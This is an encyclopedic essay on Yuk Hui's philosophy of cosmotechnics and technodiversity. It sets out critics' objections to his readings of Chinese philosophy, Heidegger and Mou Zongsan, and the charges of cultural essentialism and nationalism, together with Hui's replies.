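# Criticisms of Yuk Hui's cosmotechnics and his replies

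## What Hui means by cosmotechnics and technodiversity

Yuk Hui is a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong who first trained as a computer engineer. According to e-flux's *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021), he wrote his doctorate at Goldsmiths in London under the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. He now holds a chair at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He is best known for arguing that there are different kinds of technology, not a single one that some peoples have developed further than others. In his view, people make and use tools within a picture of the universe and of how to live in it, and these pictures differ. He calls technology made and used in this way cosmotechnics.

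The dispute concerns six books. Hui introduced the term "cosmotechnics" in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016). *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) traces the idea of the organic in European thought up to cybernetics, the twentieth-century science of feedback and control. *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021) compares Greek tragedy with Chinese landscape painting. *Post-Europe* and *Machine and Sovereignty*, the latter on technology and the nation-state, both came out in 2024. In the newest, *Kant Machine* (2026), Hui uses Kant to examine the limits of AI, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026). Hui also published essays and gave interviews between the books, and he often states his position more plainly there. The dates matter because several passages that look like replies to critics were written before the criticism.

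### Heidegger's two kinds of technology

The idea grew out of a discomfort that Hui described to the editor Brian Kuan Wood in *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 1* (2022). After about ten years of study, he noticed that the philosophy of technology he had learned as universal was European, and perhaps a little American. Its most influential figure in continental Europe was Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whose 1949 Bremen lecture became the essay "The Question Concerning Technology".

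Heidegger asked what technology essentially is, and he gave different answers for the ancient and the modern world. The Greek word *technē* covered the work of both craftsmen and artists. Heidegger understood it as *poiesis*, or bringing-forth, in which the maker lets something come to light. Modern technology has a different essence, which he called *Gestell*, usually translated as enframing. Under enframing, everything appears as "standing reserve", a stock of resources to measure, order and use. A river, for example, appears as a source of hydroelectric power. Enframing is therefore a relation between people and the world, not a machine or a set of machines, and Heidegger held that there is nothing technological about it.

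Hui accepts a good deal of this, but he objects that Heidegger leaves no room for other traditions. In an interview with the Brazilian philosopher Jelson Oliveira, *Entrevista com Yuk Hui* (2021), he asked where ancient Indian, Chinese or Amazonian technology would fit. It is not modern technology, but it is not Greek *technē* either, since Heidegger ties *technē* to the unconcealment of Being, which was not the central question of East Asian philosophy. Hui told Wood that many readers in China, Japan and Korea missed this difficulty and equated *technē* with their own traditions and enframing with Westernization. As a result, they describe their own past in terms that Heidegger took from the Greeks.

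This idea explains the title of Hui's 2016 book and its startling proposal that technics "in the sense we understand it today" never existed in China. He adds that he means technics as certain European philosophers define it. He is denying that China had this philosophical concept, not that people there made things such as paper and clocks. Hui distinguishes three words that English speakers tend to treat as the same: *technics* for all making and practice anywhere, *technē* for the Greek conception of it, and *technology* for the turn towards ever more automation that began in modern Europe.

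Hui illustrates the difference with myths. In the Greek story, the Titan Prometheus steals fire for humans and Zeus has him chained to a cliff, so technics begins in theft and revolt. Chinese stories credit agriculture and medicine to Shennong, the "divine farmer", who risked poisoning himself by trying hundreds of plants to find out which were edible. In these stories people owe their skills to the benevolence of an ancient sage rather than to rebellion. Hui infers that the two peoples placed gods, humans, tools and cosmos in different relations. That seems fair, but a myth is evidence of how people accounted for their tools, and much weaker evidence that the tools themselves developed differently.

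### The antinomy

The same gap runs through the argument that Hui puts at the centre of his project. He states it as an antinomy, Kant's term for a pair of statements that contradict each other although each has good arguments behind it. In his essay *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017) the pair runs roughly as follows:

- *Thesis.* Technology is an anthropological universal. Human beings everywhere use it to store memory outside themselves and to free their organs for other work.
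- *Antithesis.* Technology is not anthropologically universal. Particular cosmologies enable it and constrain it, in ways that go beyond function or usefulness, so there is no single technology but many cosmotechnics.

The thesis comes largely from André Leroi-Gourhan, a French anthropologist and palaeontologist, who explained technical variety by distinguishing a universal "technical tendency" from local "technical facts". The invention of the wheel belongs to the tendency, while whether the wheel has spokes is a technical fact that depends on the accidents of the surroundings. Hui accepts the tendency, but he argues that surroundings alone cannot explain why inventions in different cultures differ so much in kind and in pace, and that the explanation must also consider cosmology and metaphysics.

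Hui also draws on Joseph Needham, the British biochemist turned historian of Chinese science, who asked why modern science did not arise in China when Chinese techniques had been so advanced before the sixteenth century. Historians after Needham have tended to compare the same technique, such as papermaking, in different places to see who was ahead. Hui told Oliveira that this distorts the question. On his reading, Needham held that Chinese and Western techniques rest on different ways of knowing, and anyone who ranks them on one scale assumes there is only one technology.

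Hui told Wood that each statement in the antinomy is correct when taken alone. In the 2016 book he separates the function of tools, which extend the body in much the same way for everybody, from their meaning, which varies with the cosmology of the people who use them. If that were his whole claim, the two statements would not contradict each other, and few would object to the idea that people understand the same tools differently.

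Hui also makes a stronger claim. He told Wood that cosmology is always at work in the invention, development and use of technologies. This amounts to a causal claim that beliefs about the cosmos shape what people build and how they later change it. In the introduction to the 2016 book, he moves between the two versions. At one point he writes only that people in different cultures may perceive and reflect on technics differently, but ten pages later he writes that technologies have autonomy only within a cosmological setting. The weaker version is hard to deny and doesn't require engineers to do anything differently. The stronger version would matter a great deal if true, but it needs evidence from the history of actual techniques.

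### The definition, part by part

In the 2017 essay, Hui defined cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities", which include both craft and art. In 2016 he had referred to the cosmic order and the moral order. He has called the definition preliminary each time.

The cosmic order is what people think the world consists of and how they think its parts relate to one another. It varies with "which and whose cosmos" is meant, in Hui's phrase. Many classical Chinese thinkers believed that heaven and human affairs resonated so closely that a ruler should not execute criminals in spring. The moral order covers what people owe to each other and to other beings, and the example shows that the two orders can be hard to separate.

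For Hui, the cosmic and moral orders meet in technical activity. He borrows a case from the anthropologist Tim Ingold, who reports that the Cree of northeastern Canada say reindeer are easy to kill because the animals offer themselves to the hunter out of goodwill. The hunter's use of his weapon therefore involves both a belief about what animals are and a duty towards them. Hui's standard Chinese example is medicine, in which physicians describe the patient's body with the terms that cosmologists use for everything else, such as yin and yang. In Chinese thought generally, he looks for the connection between the two orders in the relation between Qi (器), tools or vessels, and Dao (道), the "way" that Chinese texts place above all forms.

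In *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, the philosopher Marco Pavanini argues that, for Hui, technical practice comes first and people acquire both a cosmic and a moral order through it. He rejects the reading in which a people first has a cosmology, then a morality, and then finds tools to connect them. On Pavanini's reading, tools are more than carriers of ideas. He goes on to make the stronger claim that a culture's cosmotechnics "defines it as that culture".

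The modern West also has a cosmotechnics, which Hui identifies with what the anthropologist Philippe Descola calls naturalism, the opposition between culture and nature that became dominant in Europe in the seventeenth century. In it, the cosmos is a stock of resources to exploit, the moral part is the conviction that people should master nature for human good, and industry joins the two. Hui thus treats Heidegger's enframing as one cosmotechnics among several, rather than as the fate of all technology. Calling something a cosmotechnics doesn't imply approval, since a society's cosmotechnics can ruin its rivers. Hui therefore needs a further argument for wanting many cosmotechnics.

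### From one technology to many

He draws that argument from history. If technics depends on cosmology, a country that imports machines on a large scale also imports some of the cosmology behind them. Most countries outside Europe did not import these machines freely. After the British defeated the Qing dynasty in the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, Chinese reformers concluded that their country lacked technology. They hoped to adopt Western instruments and keep Chinese thought unchanged. Hui calls this hope rather "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, and judges that it failed because the new technology undermined the thought that was supposed to govern it.

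In *For a Planetary Thinking*, an essay for e-flux, Hui argues that the conquest of markets came together with the conquest of land, contrary to Kant's expectation in 1795 that the spirit of commerce would lead peoples towards peace. The result of these conquests, he told Oliveira, is a "mono-technological culture", in which modern technology largely determines how human beings relate to other beings and to the cosmos. He blames this culture for exhausting the earth's resources and destroying the environment.

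Hui therefore argued in a 2017 essay that every non-European culture must work out its own cosmotechnics and the history of that cosmotechnics. By the end of the essay, he had extended this demand to every culture. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, he attempts the task himself, with China as the test case. In the first part, he traces the relation between tools and the "way" from Confucius and Laozi to the present. In the second, he turns to modern technology and asks how to overcome modernity without repeating the mistakes of those who tried before, including the philosophers of Japan's Kyoto School, whose programme ended in support for total war.

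Hui intends the history to help people recover their own categories and then take up modern technology again within them. He says outright that he neither rejects modern technology nor proposes a return to the past. In the 2016 book he writes that simply reviving the old metaphysics is not enough, that science has shown many ancient ways of thinking to be full of misconceptions, and that he is not defending cultural purity, since peoples have always passed techniques to one another. He adds that countries that lived through colonization have changed so much that the global technological condition is now their own. In the 2017 essay he sets his project apart from traditionalists such as the French esotericist René Guénon and the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin. He wrote these passages to head off a misreading he expected, not to reply to a critic of cosmotechnics.

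Hui cites precedent to argue that an old framework can be remade to accommodate new machines. Chinese thinkers rebuilt their framework of knowledge after the decline of the Zhou dynasty, again after the arrival of Buddhism, and again after the Opium Wars. Only the last case involved modern technology, and by Hui's account in 2017 the attempt did not succeed, because the reformers understood technology too poorly and were too eager to find Chinese equivalents for Western terms. Hui has no successful example involving modern technology yet, though he can say that we now know what the reformers got wrong.

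Technodiversity is Hui's aim of having several kinds of technology, based on different ways of knowing, instead of one global kind. He developed the concept in *Recursivity and Contingency*. It concerns what technology might become, whereas cosmotechnics is a thesis about what technology has always been. *Planetary Thinking*, an article on Hui in the Nordic art journal Kunstkritikk, describes technodiversity as recovering forgotten techniques and finding ways of dealing with technology that serve other purposes. A wider choice of gadgets would not achieve this, and neither would China or Russia overtaking the United States in the present race. Hui regards that outcome as the same geopolitics under a different leader.

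Hui conceded in 2017 that he had explained his motives but did not yet have a program. In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), he called technodiversity a program for exploring alternatives to consumerist innovation and to the rivalry of nation-states.

Some critics of this position say that Hui misreads Chinese philosophy, or treats schools that long disagreed as a single tradition. Others say that a theory that assigns each culture its own cosmotechnics treats cultures as fixed and gives nationalists respectable language for their views. Still others accept his ideal but see no way to achieve it, because global capitalism and the competition over AI put any country that stops to build something different at a disadvantage.

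## Whether Hui reads Chinese philosophy soundly

China is the only case Hui has worked out at length. If he has misread Chinese philosophy, his general theory might still hold, but it would lose most of its evidence.

### Qi and Dao

An ancient commentary on the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination, pairs Dao, which is "above forms", with Qi (器), which is "below forms". A Qi takes up space, as Hui explains, and the character shows four mouths or containers guarded by a dog in the middle. Dao is harder to define. According to the first line of the *Dao De Jing*, the founding text of Daoism, any dao that people can put into words is not the eternal one.

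In 2016 Hui argued that Chinese thinkers repeatedly tried to reunite Qi with Dao, and that these attempts are what China has in place of a philosophy of technics. He sums up the changing relation between the two in formulas such as "Qi carries Dao" and "Qi in the service of Dao". In *Philosophy of Technology in China* (2017), he told the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink that there were two renewals before the Opium Wars. In the first, the early Confucians grounded political and personal conduct in a felt bond between humans and the heavens. In the second, in the eleventh century, the Neo-Confucians added accounts of how the cosmos began, in order to reaffirm that the cosmic and moral orders were one. Hui writes in the 2016 book that in modern China a "superficial and reductive materialism" finally separated Qi from Dao altogether, which he calls the country's own "end of metaphysics".

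The meaning of Qi changes a good deal over the history Hui tells. In the Confucian *Book of Rituals* it means the vessels used in ceremonies, and people can maintain morality only by using them properly. The chapter titles of Hui's book indicate that the Daoist example is a knife, the Tang dynasty example is writing, and the Ming example is Song Yingxing's encyclopedia of crafts. After the Opium Wars, the discussion turns to Western machinery. A bronze vessel, an essay and a steamship have little in common as technology. Hui may be right that Chinese writers kept returning to the relation between concrete means and the order they ought to serve, but that is a broader subject than technics.

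### Pao Ding's knife

Hui's best-known example, which he recounts in his 2017 essay, comes from the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic. The butcher Pao Ding tells a duke that he loves Dao more than skill. When he started, he saw only the whole bullock. Three years later he saw its parts. Now he works without looking, following the animal's natural structure and slipping the blade into the gaps. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, while a good one cuts through tendon and needs a new knife every year. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it still looks freshly sharpened. At a difficult spot he slows down and feels for the way through. The duke says this has taught him how to live.

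Hui concludes that only Dao can perfect technics, so nobody can do it by perfecting a tool or a skill. He also concedes that the story appears in a section on living and is mainly about living rather than technics.

The story is still useful to Hui. The duke can learn about life from a butcher only if the butcher has described good work convincingly, so the story's author must have had some view of what good work is. In this view, a tool works best and lasts longest when its user follows the structure of the material. Hui can fairly cite this as an ideal of tool use.

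The story is much weaker evidence about technology. Pao Ding did not make his knife and has no wish to improve it, so we learn nothing about invention or design. The text also doesn't clearly set Dao against skill, since Pao Ding needed years of practice before he could work as he does. Greek writers knew about following the joints too. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates advises thinkers to divide a subject where it naturally divides, and not to break it up like a bad butcher. Plato draws a lesson about definitions and the *Zhuangzi* one about living, which suits Hui's view that people in different cultures find different meanings in the same technique. But because the technique is the same, the example doesn't support his stronger claim that cosmology shapes what people build.

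Ratto Vaquer (2022) makes a related argument in *Considerazioni sulla concezione cosmotecnica di Hui*, that the link Hui describes between technics and metaphysics is not limited to Chinese culture. Hui could accept this, since he thinks every culture has a cosmotechnics, but he would still have to say what is distinctive about China's.

### Mou Zongsan and Kant

Here Hui relies on Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), a leading figure in New Confucianism, a movement that developed in Taiwan and Hong Kong after the Second World War. Kant distinguished phenomena, things as they appear to us, from noumena, things as they are in themselves. He held that humans know only phenomena because they depend on their senses. Knowing noumena directly would take what he called intellectual intuition, which he denied humans have. Mou held that humans can have it, and that Chinese philosophy recognizes and cultivates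 it.

Mou used this idea to answer Needham's question of why modern science did not arise in China. He argued that Chinese thinkers concentrated on the noumenon and treated appearances as a stepping stone to it, while European thinkers kept to appearances and became very good at analysing them. He thought China could still develop science from its own tradition, because the heart-mind (*xin*), which has access to the noumenon, can limit itself and become an ordinary knower of facts.

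Hui finds this too idealist. He complains that Mou largely disregarded technics, and he wrote the second half of the 2016 book partly to correct him. But he keeps Mou's premise, writing that Chinese thought has always put the noumenon first and that a different cosmotechnics developed in China "precisely because of this philosophical attitude". This is a large claim to base on Mou, a twentieth-century philosopher who read his own tradition through Kant and whose proposal, as Hui acknowledges, many Chinese intellectuals questioned.

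Mou's Kantian vocabulary also conflicts with Hui's own rules. In the 2016 book, Hui says he wants to avoid any "symmetry of concepts", in which a scholar starts from a European term and looks for its Chinese counterpart. In e-flux's *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics*, he calls such equivalences an illusion that arose from the hurry to modernize. In the 2017 essay, he says that one of the equivalences we must undo is Chinese translators' rendering of "metaphysics" as the study of what is above forms. Yet in the same paragraph he writes that, for his purposes, Dao belongs to the noumenon and Qi to the phenomenon.

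In Hui's defence, he drops the comparison with Kant almost at once. He adds that a person can "infinitize" Qi through art and so enter the noumenon, which Kant would have ruled out. Hui's method allows similarities that bring out a deeper difference, and this could be one of them.

Mou's argument depends on Dao and the noumenon being equivalent. He contradicts Kant only if what a sage grasps in Dao is what Kant placed beyond human knowledge. If the two are different, Mou has described some other capacity, and Kant's denial stands. Hui therefore can't reject this equivalence without giving up much of what he takes from Mou.

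### Tragedy and *xuan*

In *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021), Hui contrasts two kinds of logic, which he explains in *A Conversation on Art and Cosmotechnics, Part 2* (Hui and Wood, 2022). A Greek tragedy starts from a contradiction that nobody can resolve. For example, the law of the family requires Antigone to bury her brother, and the law of the city forbids it. Hui calls thought that tries to reconcile such contradictions "tragist", to distinguish it from "tragic" in the sense of sad. He also finds it in modern art, where Marcel Duchamp exhibited a urinal and enlarged the concept of art by negating it.

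Daoist thinkers also begin with opposites, but theirs flow into each other, as yin and yang do. The key word is *xuan* ("dark" or "mysterious"). The *Dao De Jing* applies it to both nothing and being, then adds "xuan and again xuan". Hui reads this phrase as a loop that joins the two opposites without conflict.

Hui's main examples are *shanshui* ("mountain and water") paintings, the classical Chinese landscapes. Qiu explains how Hui connects them to *xuan* in *Yuk Hui. Art and Cosmotechnics* (2025), a review for the journal Philosophy in Review. The painter offers a hazy image instead of an exact outline so that people sense something formless. Eventually the viewer feels contained in the painting instead of confronting it as an object. For Hui, painting is thus a technical activity that opens people to Dao.

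In *Technology After Hegemony*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Bryan Norton (2022) found Hui's contrast between East and West too general. He noted that Hui at one point treats Europe and the United States as a single entity in art and philosophy. He also thought Hui's book spends much of its length reconstructing Heidegger and the French sinologist François Jullien. But he judged that the comparison's strengths made up for the overgeneralization.

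Hui had already admitted how broad his contrast was. In 2020 he told Nathan Gardels, in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, "at risk of oversimplification", that Chinese thought is fundamentally relational. He borrows from Jullien, and in an interview on the Gwangju Biennale's website he cites Jullien's argument that Chinese thought has no ontology, or theory of being. But Jullien once said in a public discussion that the Chinese had developed a way of thinking to avoid tragedy, and Hui objected that people cannot avoid something they don't know. Hui told Wood about this a month before Norton's review came out, so he was not replying to it. The disagreement is also small, since both men assume that China lacked tragedy in the Greek sense.

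A case in the Confucian classic *Mencius* tests this assumption. A questioner asks what the sage-king Shun would do if his father committed murder. Mencius answers that Shun would let the judge arrest his father, but would then give up the throne, secretly carry him off to the seashore, and live there happily. Chinese writers evidently knew the conflict between family and state. But Mencius finds a way out without catastrophe, which broadly fits Hui's contrast. The contrast may hold as a difference of emphasis, though a few famous works on each side can't establish how two civilizations reason.

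### A humane heaven or an indifferent one

Qiu makes the more serious objection that Hui never addresses a disagreement among Chinese philosophers over whether the order of the cosmos is humane. Mencius thought it is, and that people benefit from following heaven, while the Daoists thought it can be indifferent. The *Dao De Jing* compares all things under heaven and earth to straw dogs, which people used in a ritual and then threw away.

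Whether heaven is humane matters because cosmotechnics is supposed to unite the cosmic order with the moral order. If heaven is humane, people who align their tools with it can expect to serve human good, but if it is indifferent, they may have to give up the idea that human good comes first. A follower of Mencius and a Daoist could therefore agree that technics should accord with the cosmos and still disagree about whether to build a particular dam. Qiu suggests that it might be better to begin with empathy for the people near us than with the cosmos.

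Hui does not seem to have replied to Qiu, but his earlier work suggests a partial answer. The 2016 book has separate chapters on Qi and Dao in Daoism and in Confucianism, and he notes in the 2017 essay that Qi has different meanings in different doctrines. On the decisive point, however, he treats the two schools alike, saying that both assume a heart or mind that resonates with the world around it, and that Chinese cosmology is "ultimately a moral cosmology". The line about straw dogs is hard to reconcile with that claim. Hui could say instead that China has had several cosmotechnics, which his definition would allow, but then he could no longer present the history of Chinese thought as a single search for the same unity.

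### Declining philology

Hui gave his general defence eight years before Qiu's review. He told Lovink that readers who know Chinese philosophy well would notice his unconventional framework, and that he avoids "falling prey to philological debates". In the 2016 book, he similarly admits that his generalizations and unconventional readings have "limits and prejudices", but says he could not carry out the project without them. He also faults many sinologists for treating concepts as isolated and static.

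This defence is reasonable for one part of his project. A philosopher may put an old text to new use, and if the story of Pao Ding helps an engineer to think differently, it hardly matters what its author meant. But Hui also makes claims about the past. He says that Chinese thinkers sought the unity of Qi and Dao for more than two thousand years, and that a philosophical attitude caused technics to develop differently in China. Scholars could show either claim to be false, and declining to discuss the texts doesn't defend them. Qiu's objection rests on two well-known views of heaven, not on fine points of philology.

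Detailed criticism of the Qi-Dao history by sinologists or historians of Chinese technology is hard to find in Chinese or English, as is any reply by Hui to such critics. Other scholars have praised the book. In *Varieties of Technological Experience* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), the philosopher Carl Mitcham called its account of Qi and Dao an "original, provocative achievement". On his website, Hui quotes the media researcher Gabriele de Seta, who described the book as an "alternative history" and a "provocative speculative fugue". This praise doesn't establish that the history is accurate. Specialists may have written little about it because they agree with Hui, or because they don't regard the book as history at all.

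### Heidegger and Mao

Lovink was more concerned with Hui's reliance on Heidegger than with the ancient texts. He asked why China should need to respond to Heidegger, whom he called a "German fascist philosopher", and why the way out of Western philosophy had to go through Western philosophy. Hui answered that Heidegger had turned technology from a social and economic question into a metaphysical one, and so prepared a framework for dialogue with other traditions. He said the "detour" through Heidegger was necessary to compare East and West systematically.

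Hui himself warned in 2016 that Chinese philosophers would reach an impasse if they relied on Heidegger's "fundamentally Occidental" analysis. In *After Europe, Before the World*, the Substack writer alextglee doubts that Hui has escaped this impasse. The essay concerns *Post-Europe* (2024), in which Hui rejects Heidegger's longing for a homeland and proposes to think from homelessness instead. The essay argues that Hui still accepts Heidegger's picture of modernity as a crisis of homelessness, and so may repeat Europe "at the level of the question itself".

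The detour explains well why Hui starts with Heidegger. Many East Asian philosophers already discussed technology in Heidegger's terms, so somebody had to examine those terms. It is less clear that Hui ever stops relying on Heidegger. He uses metaphysics to explain Chinese technology because he learned that approach from Heidegger. Mitcham points out that Needham explained China's failure to develop modern science by geographical, political, economic and religious conditions. Mitcham expected most readers to side with Needham's view of science and to find Hui's long engagement with Heidegger "at best, strained".

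Lovink also asked why Mao was missing from the book, although China under Mao had industrialized differently from the Soviet Union. Hui said Lovink was "absolutely right", and that he was developing a project on the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) with two friends. He called the Cultural Revolution an "extreme form of Westernisation", even though China was then largely isolated. His reasons were that it promoted intensive industrialization, and that Chinese Marxists had adopted a European concept of technology as if it were universal. He thought the Cultural Revolution also prepared the way for Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms.

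The omission is awkward, because Hui also told Lovink that the Chinese stopped distinguishing their own Qi from Western technology in the second half of the twentieth century. He added that the philosophy of technology did not exist in China as a discipline until the 1990s, since everything came under the Marxist heading of "dialectics of nature". In *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, Liu traces the subject through five stages over seventy years and counts forty of those years as an established discipline, which would put the discipline's beginnings in about the 1980s. Hui and Liu may differ mainly over what they count as philosophy of technology.

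"Westernisation" is also an odd description of Mao's health policy. During the Cultural Revolution the state trained large numbers of "barefoot doctors", villagers who treated their neighbours with acupuncture and herbs as well as Western drugs. Chinese medicine is Hui's standard example of Chinese cosmotechnics. He might reply that the state kept the remedies but discarded the cosmology behind them. That may well be right, but he would need to study the Mao years to show it.

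## Whether cosmotechnics treats cultures as fixed and serves nationalism

Hui often writes as though every culture had its own cosmotechnics. This exposes him to the charge of cultural essentialism, the view that a culture has an inner nature that explains what its members think and make. Some people are hard to assign to a single cosmotechnics, such as a barefoot doctor who used acupuncture on one patient and Western drugs on the next. The charge that Hui helps nationalists needs a separate answer, because a theory can avoid essentialism and still give a government a reason to dismiss foreign criticism.

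### One culture, one cosmology

In his 2022 review of *Art and Cosmotechnics*, Norton asked how Hui's project could avoid "new forms of cultural essentialism". He quoted Hui's statement that "each culture has its own cosmology", which Hui attributes to the culture's geography and its people's imagination. Norton thought Hui sometimes fell back on essentialism in such phrasing, although he also thought Hui's most urgent aim was to get past both universalism and tribalism. Hui does not seem to have replied to Norton by name.

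Read strictly, the sentence doesn't imply that cultures are fixed, because people who produce a cosmology by imagination can later imagine a different one. In his 2017 essay, Hui doubted that anyone could restore "indigenous natures", because the modern epoch had transformed them too much. Someone who believed in fixed cultural natures would expect them to have survived. In a footnote, Hui expected to disagree about this with the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, who regards Amerindian thought as far from obsolete.

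Hui gives each culture a single cosmology, but, as Qiu pointed out, Mencius and the Daoists disagreed about whether heaven was humane. The Russian philosopher Eugene Kuchinov (2020), in *The Dream of Cosmotechnics*, raised the same problem about the West. He cited Michel Foucault's observation that technical knowledge in eighteenth-century Europe was not universal until the state became involved, and asked Hui whether there might be many technics "inside" Prometheus too. If so, Europe never had a single cosmotechnics either. Hui replied by discussing Greek myth and Heidegger's return to the earliest Greek philosophers, but did not address the eighteenth century.

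Hui had given a better answer earlier that year to the Norwegian writer Anders Dunker. He said locality should mean systems of knowledge and need not involve ethnic groups. He borrowed Foucault's term *episteme*, roughly the conditions under which people can count something as knowledge. His example was his father's pharmacy in Hong Kong. A Chinese doctor cannot prove that the body's vital energy, qi (氣), exists, but Hui regards Chinese medicine as an empirical science that has worked for two thousand years, based on a different theory of knowledge. He would still send a cancer patient to a surgeon first and use Chinese medicine for the recovery.

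This answer removes ancestry from the theory, since anybody can study medicine, but the theory still seems to assume that each culture has a single cosmology. Foucault wrote that in a given culture at a given moment "there is always only one episteme". Hui cites this definition in *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, then loosens it so that several epistemes can coexist. He has to loosen it because the Hong Kong of his childhood had two kinds of medicine side by side. But if one city can contain several systems of knowledge, it is hard to see why a whole culture should have a single cosmology of its own.

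Hui is more convincing when he works on a smaller scale. Norton recalls an anecdote from Hui's first book about a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. A European programmer suggested classifying all objects on the model of a family tree. Participants from China and Japan objected that their languages have several characters for relatives on the father's and the mother's side. This objection is about kinship terms and a data structure, so anyone can check it, and it requires no theory of what Chinese culture is.

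### Europe and Asia as modern inventions

alextglee presses the charge further in the essay on *Post-Europe*. In that book Hui (2024), in *Post-Europe*, proposes to think neither by neutralizing differences nor by returning to tradition, but through an "individuation of thinking between East and West". alextglee's objection is that East and West are recent products of colonialism, war, translation and trade. Asians did not discover that they were Asian. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō announced that "Asia is one" and described it as a single living organism, which made it easy to overlook differences of class, caste and nation. The Chinese reformer Liang Qichao called for a "new citizen" when China had to start seeing itself as one nation among others.

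alextglee notes that Hui himself quotes the French philosopher Françoise Dastur's warning that talk of "Europe" is an ideological construct with colonial roots, and asks him to apply the warning to Asia. Hui does at least treat Asia as a problem. The contents list on Sequence Press' *Post-Europe* page gives his second chapter the title "'What Is Asia?': A Question". The dispute is therefore over whether he goes on relying on the category after questioning it.

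The objection concerns Hui's method as well as his labels, because he takes the word "individuation" from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Simondon thought that philosophers went wrong by starting with finished individuals and then asking how they relate. His favourite example was a crystal, which begins as an unstable solution full of potential energy. A seed crystal sets off a process that produces both the crystal and the altered solution around it, so neither existed beforehand in its final form. alextglee argues that if Hui starts with Europe and Asia and then brings them into dialogue, he has the process backwards, because he treats the two as already formed.

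Hui could reply by drawing on Simondon, who thought individuation continues after an individual has formed. Living beings keep some unresolved potential and go on changing. East and West could likewise be provisional results, real enough to start from but still open to change. Parts of the history Hui tells fit this description, such as the Neo-Confucians rebuilding their thought after Buddhism had arrived from India. But this reply commits him to the view that the encounter between East and West can produce thinking that nobody could sensibly call Eastern or Western. alextglee wants such thinking, together with a dialogue that includes Africa, Latin America and the Pacific.

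Hui himself criticizes the idea of an Asian modernity. Many historians and curators have described a Chinese, Japanese or East Asian modernity to challenge the West's exclusive claim to the term. Hui told Lovink in 2017 that this search, though carried out in the name of decolonization, amounts to Asia colonizing itself again. It accepts a single timeline on which every society passes from the pre-modern to the modern. In his later essay on the non-modern, Hui adds that national and regional modernities probably never existed and risk being "parasitical on forms of nationalism". He sees modernity as a break in how Europeans produced knowledge, beginning in the sixteenth century. Other countries underwent modernization as colonization and technology spread that knowledge, but they had no comparable break of their own.

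Hui also rejects the alternative proposed by Enrique Dussel, a Latin American philosopher who hoped that other cultures would transform European modernity through dialogue. Hui doubts that dialogue can do much while technology is transforming all the participants.

Hui's position helps counter nationalists who want to show that their country became modern on its own. But it makes modernity look like something Europeans created alone, whereas alextglee argues that Europe and Asia formed each other. Hui also defines the non-modern as what resists becoming modern "and probably won't ever be", which comes close to giving some traditions a permanent character.

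One of Hui's own examples counts against this. He quotes a song for the Science Society of China, with words by Hu Shi and a melody that Chao Yuen Ren composed in 1923, in which the singers resolve to beat and boil nature until it obeys them. Hui takes the song as evidence of how far the European view of nature had spread. But Hu Shi was one of the most celebrated Chinese intellectuals of the century, and he wrote the words in Chinese for Chinese scientists. A hundred years later, the song has some claim to be part of Chinese tradition too, just as Buddhism became part of it after arriving from abroad.

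### The Kyoto School and the polycentric world

Philosophers in wartime Japan attempted something similar to Hui. The Kyoto School, which formed around Nishida Kitarō, brought Buddhist ideas into dialogue with European philosophy. Nishida contrasted Western thought, based on being, with Eastern thought, based on nothingness. In 1942 Japanese intellectuals held a symposium on "overcoming modernity", a project in which the school was deeply involved. They associated the modern West with rationalism, individualism and a fragmented culture.

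This diagnosis led easily to a defence of empire. If Europe had fragmented the world, and Japan had both modern industry and a tradition that Europe lacked, Japan could seem to have a mission to lead others out of the European age. Japan's army was already conquering much of Asia, and the philosophers' argument made the conquest look like liberation. alextglee cites the philosopher Bernard Stevens, who thinks the school's philosophy is worth saving but must be separated from these politics.

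Hui told Lovink that the Kyoto School had wanted to overcome nationalism as well as the West, but that its "home coming" ended in fascism and imperialism. This precedent is uncomfortable for Hui because it means that a philosopher's opposition to nationalism is a poor safeguard against serving it. Unlike the Kyoto School, though, Hui doesn't propose Asia as Europe's successor or assign any nation a mission, as alextglee acknowledges.

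Lovink said that China was presenting itself as one player in a polycentric world, and that Vladimir Putin had endorsed the idea as a way to weaken American leadership. Lovink asked whether Hui was advocating a polycentric philosophy of technology.

Hui agreed that the question needed care, and described two ways of thinking about such a world. People can start from something universal and derive the differences from it, which he thought had led to multiculturalism and foreshadowed the right-wing reaction against the Enlightenment. They can also start from the differences and work towards what is common. He favoured the second, provided the differences included technological ones, because technology had put the whole world on one timeline.

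Starting from difference does little to distinguish Hui from the far right, because European New Right writers such as Alain de Benoist have long defended each people's "right to difference", often as an argument against immigration. The Finnish philosopher Jussi Backman, in *The metaphysics behind Putin’s war on Liberalism*, describes how Aleksandr Dugin uses Heidegger to attack liberalism, at a time when Putin and Xi Jinping are promoting a "multipolar" world in which liberal democracy is only one model among many. Dugin wants several great civilizations in place of one Western order. Like Dugin, Hui starts from Heidegger and thinks the West mistook its own outlook for a universal one. He told Lovink that we might follow Heidegger in looking for "another beginning".

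Hui's criticism of the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk shows how he wants to separate his own view from nationalism. Sloterdijk pictures human beings as living in many small spheres pressed together like foam. Hui told Lovink that national borders were the best illustration of the membranes this foam needs. He pointed out that Sloterdijk had called in 2016 for an effective European border policy, and that Sloterdijk's former student Marc Jongen was the philosopher of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Hui therefore prefers to think of differences as histories rather than as regions. That avoids the membranes, but it doesn't distinguish Hui from Dugin, who also denies that all peoples share one historical process.

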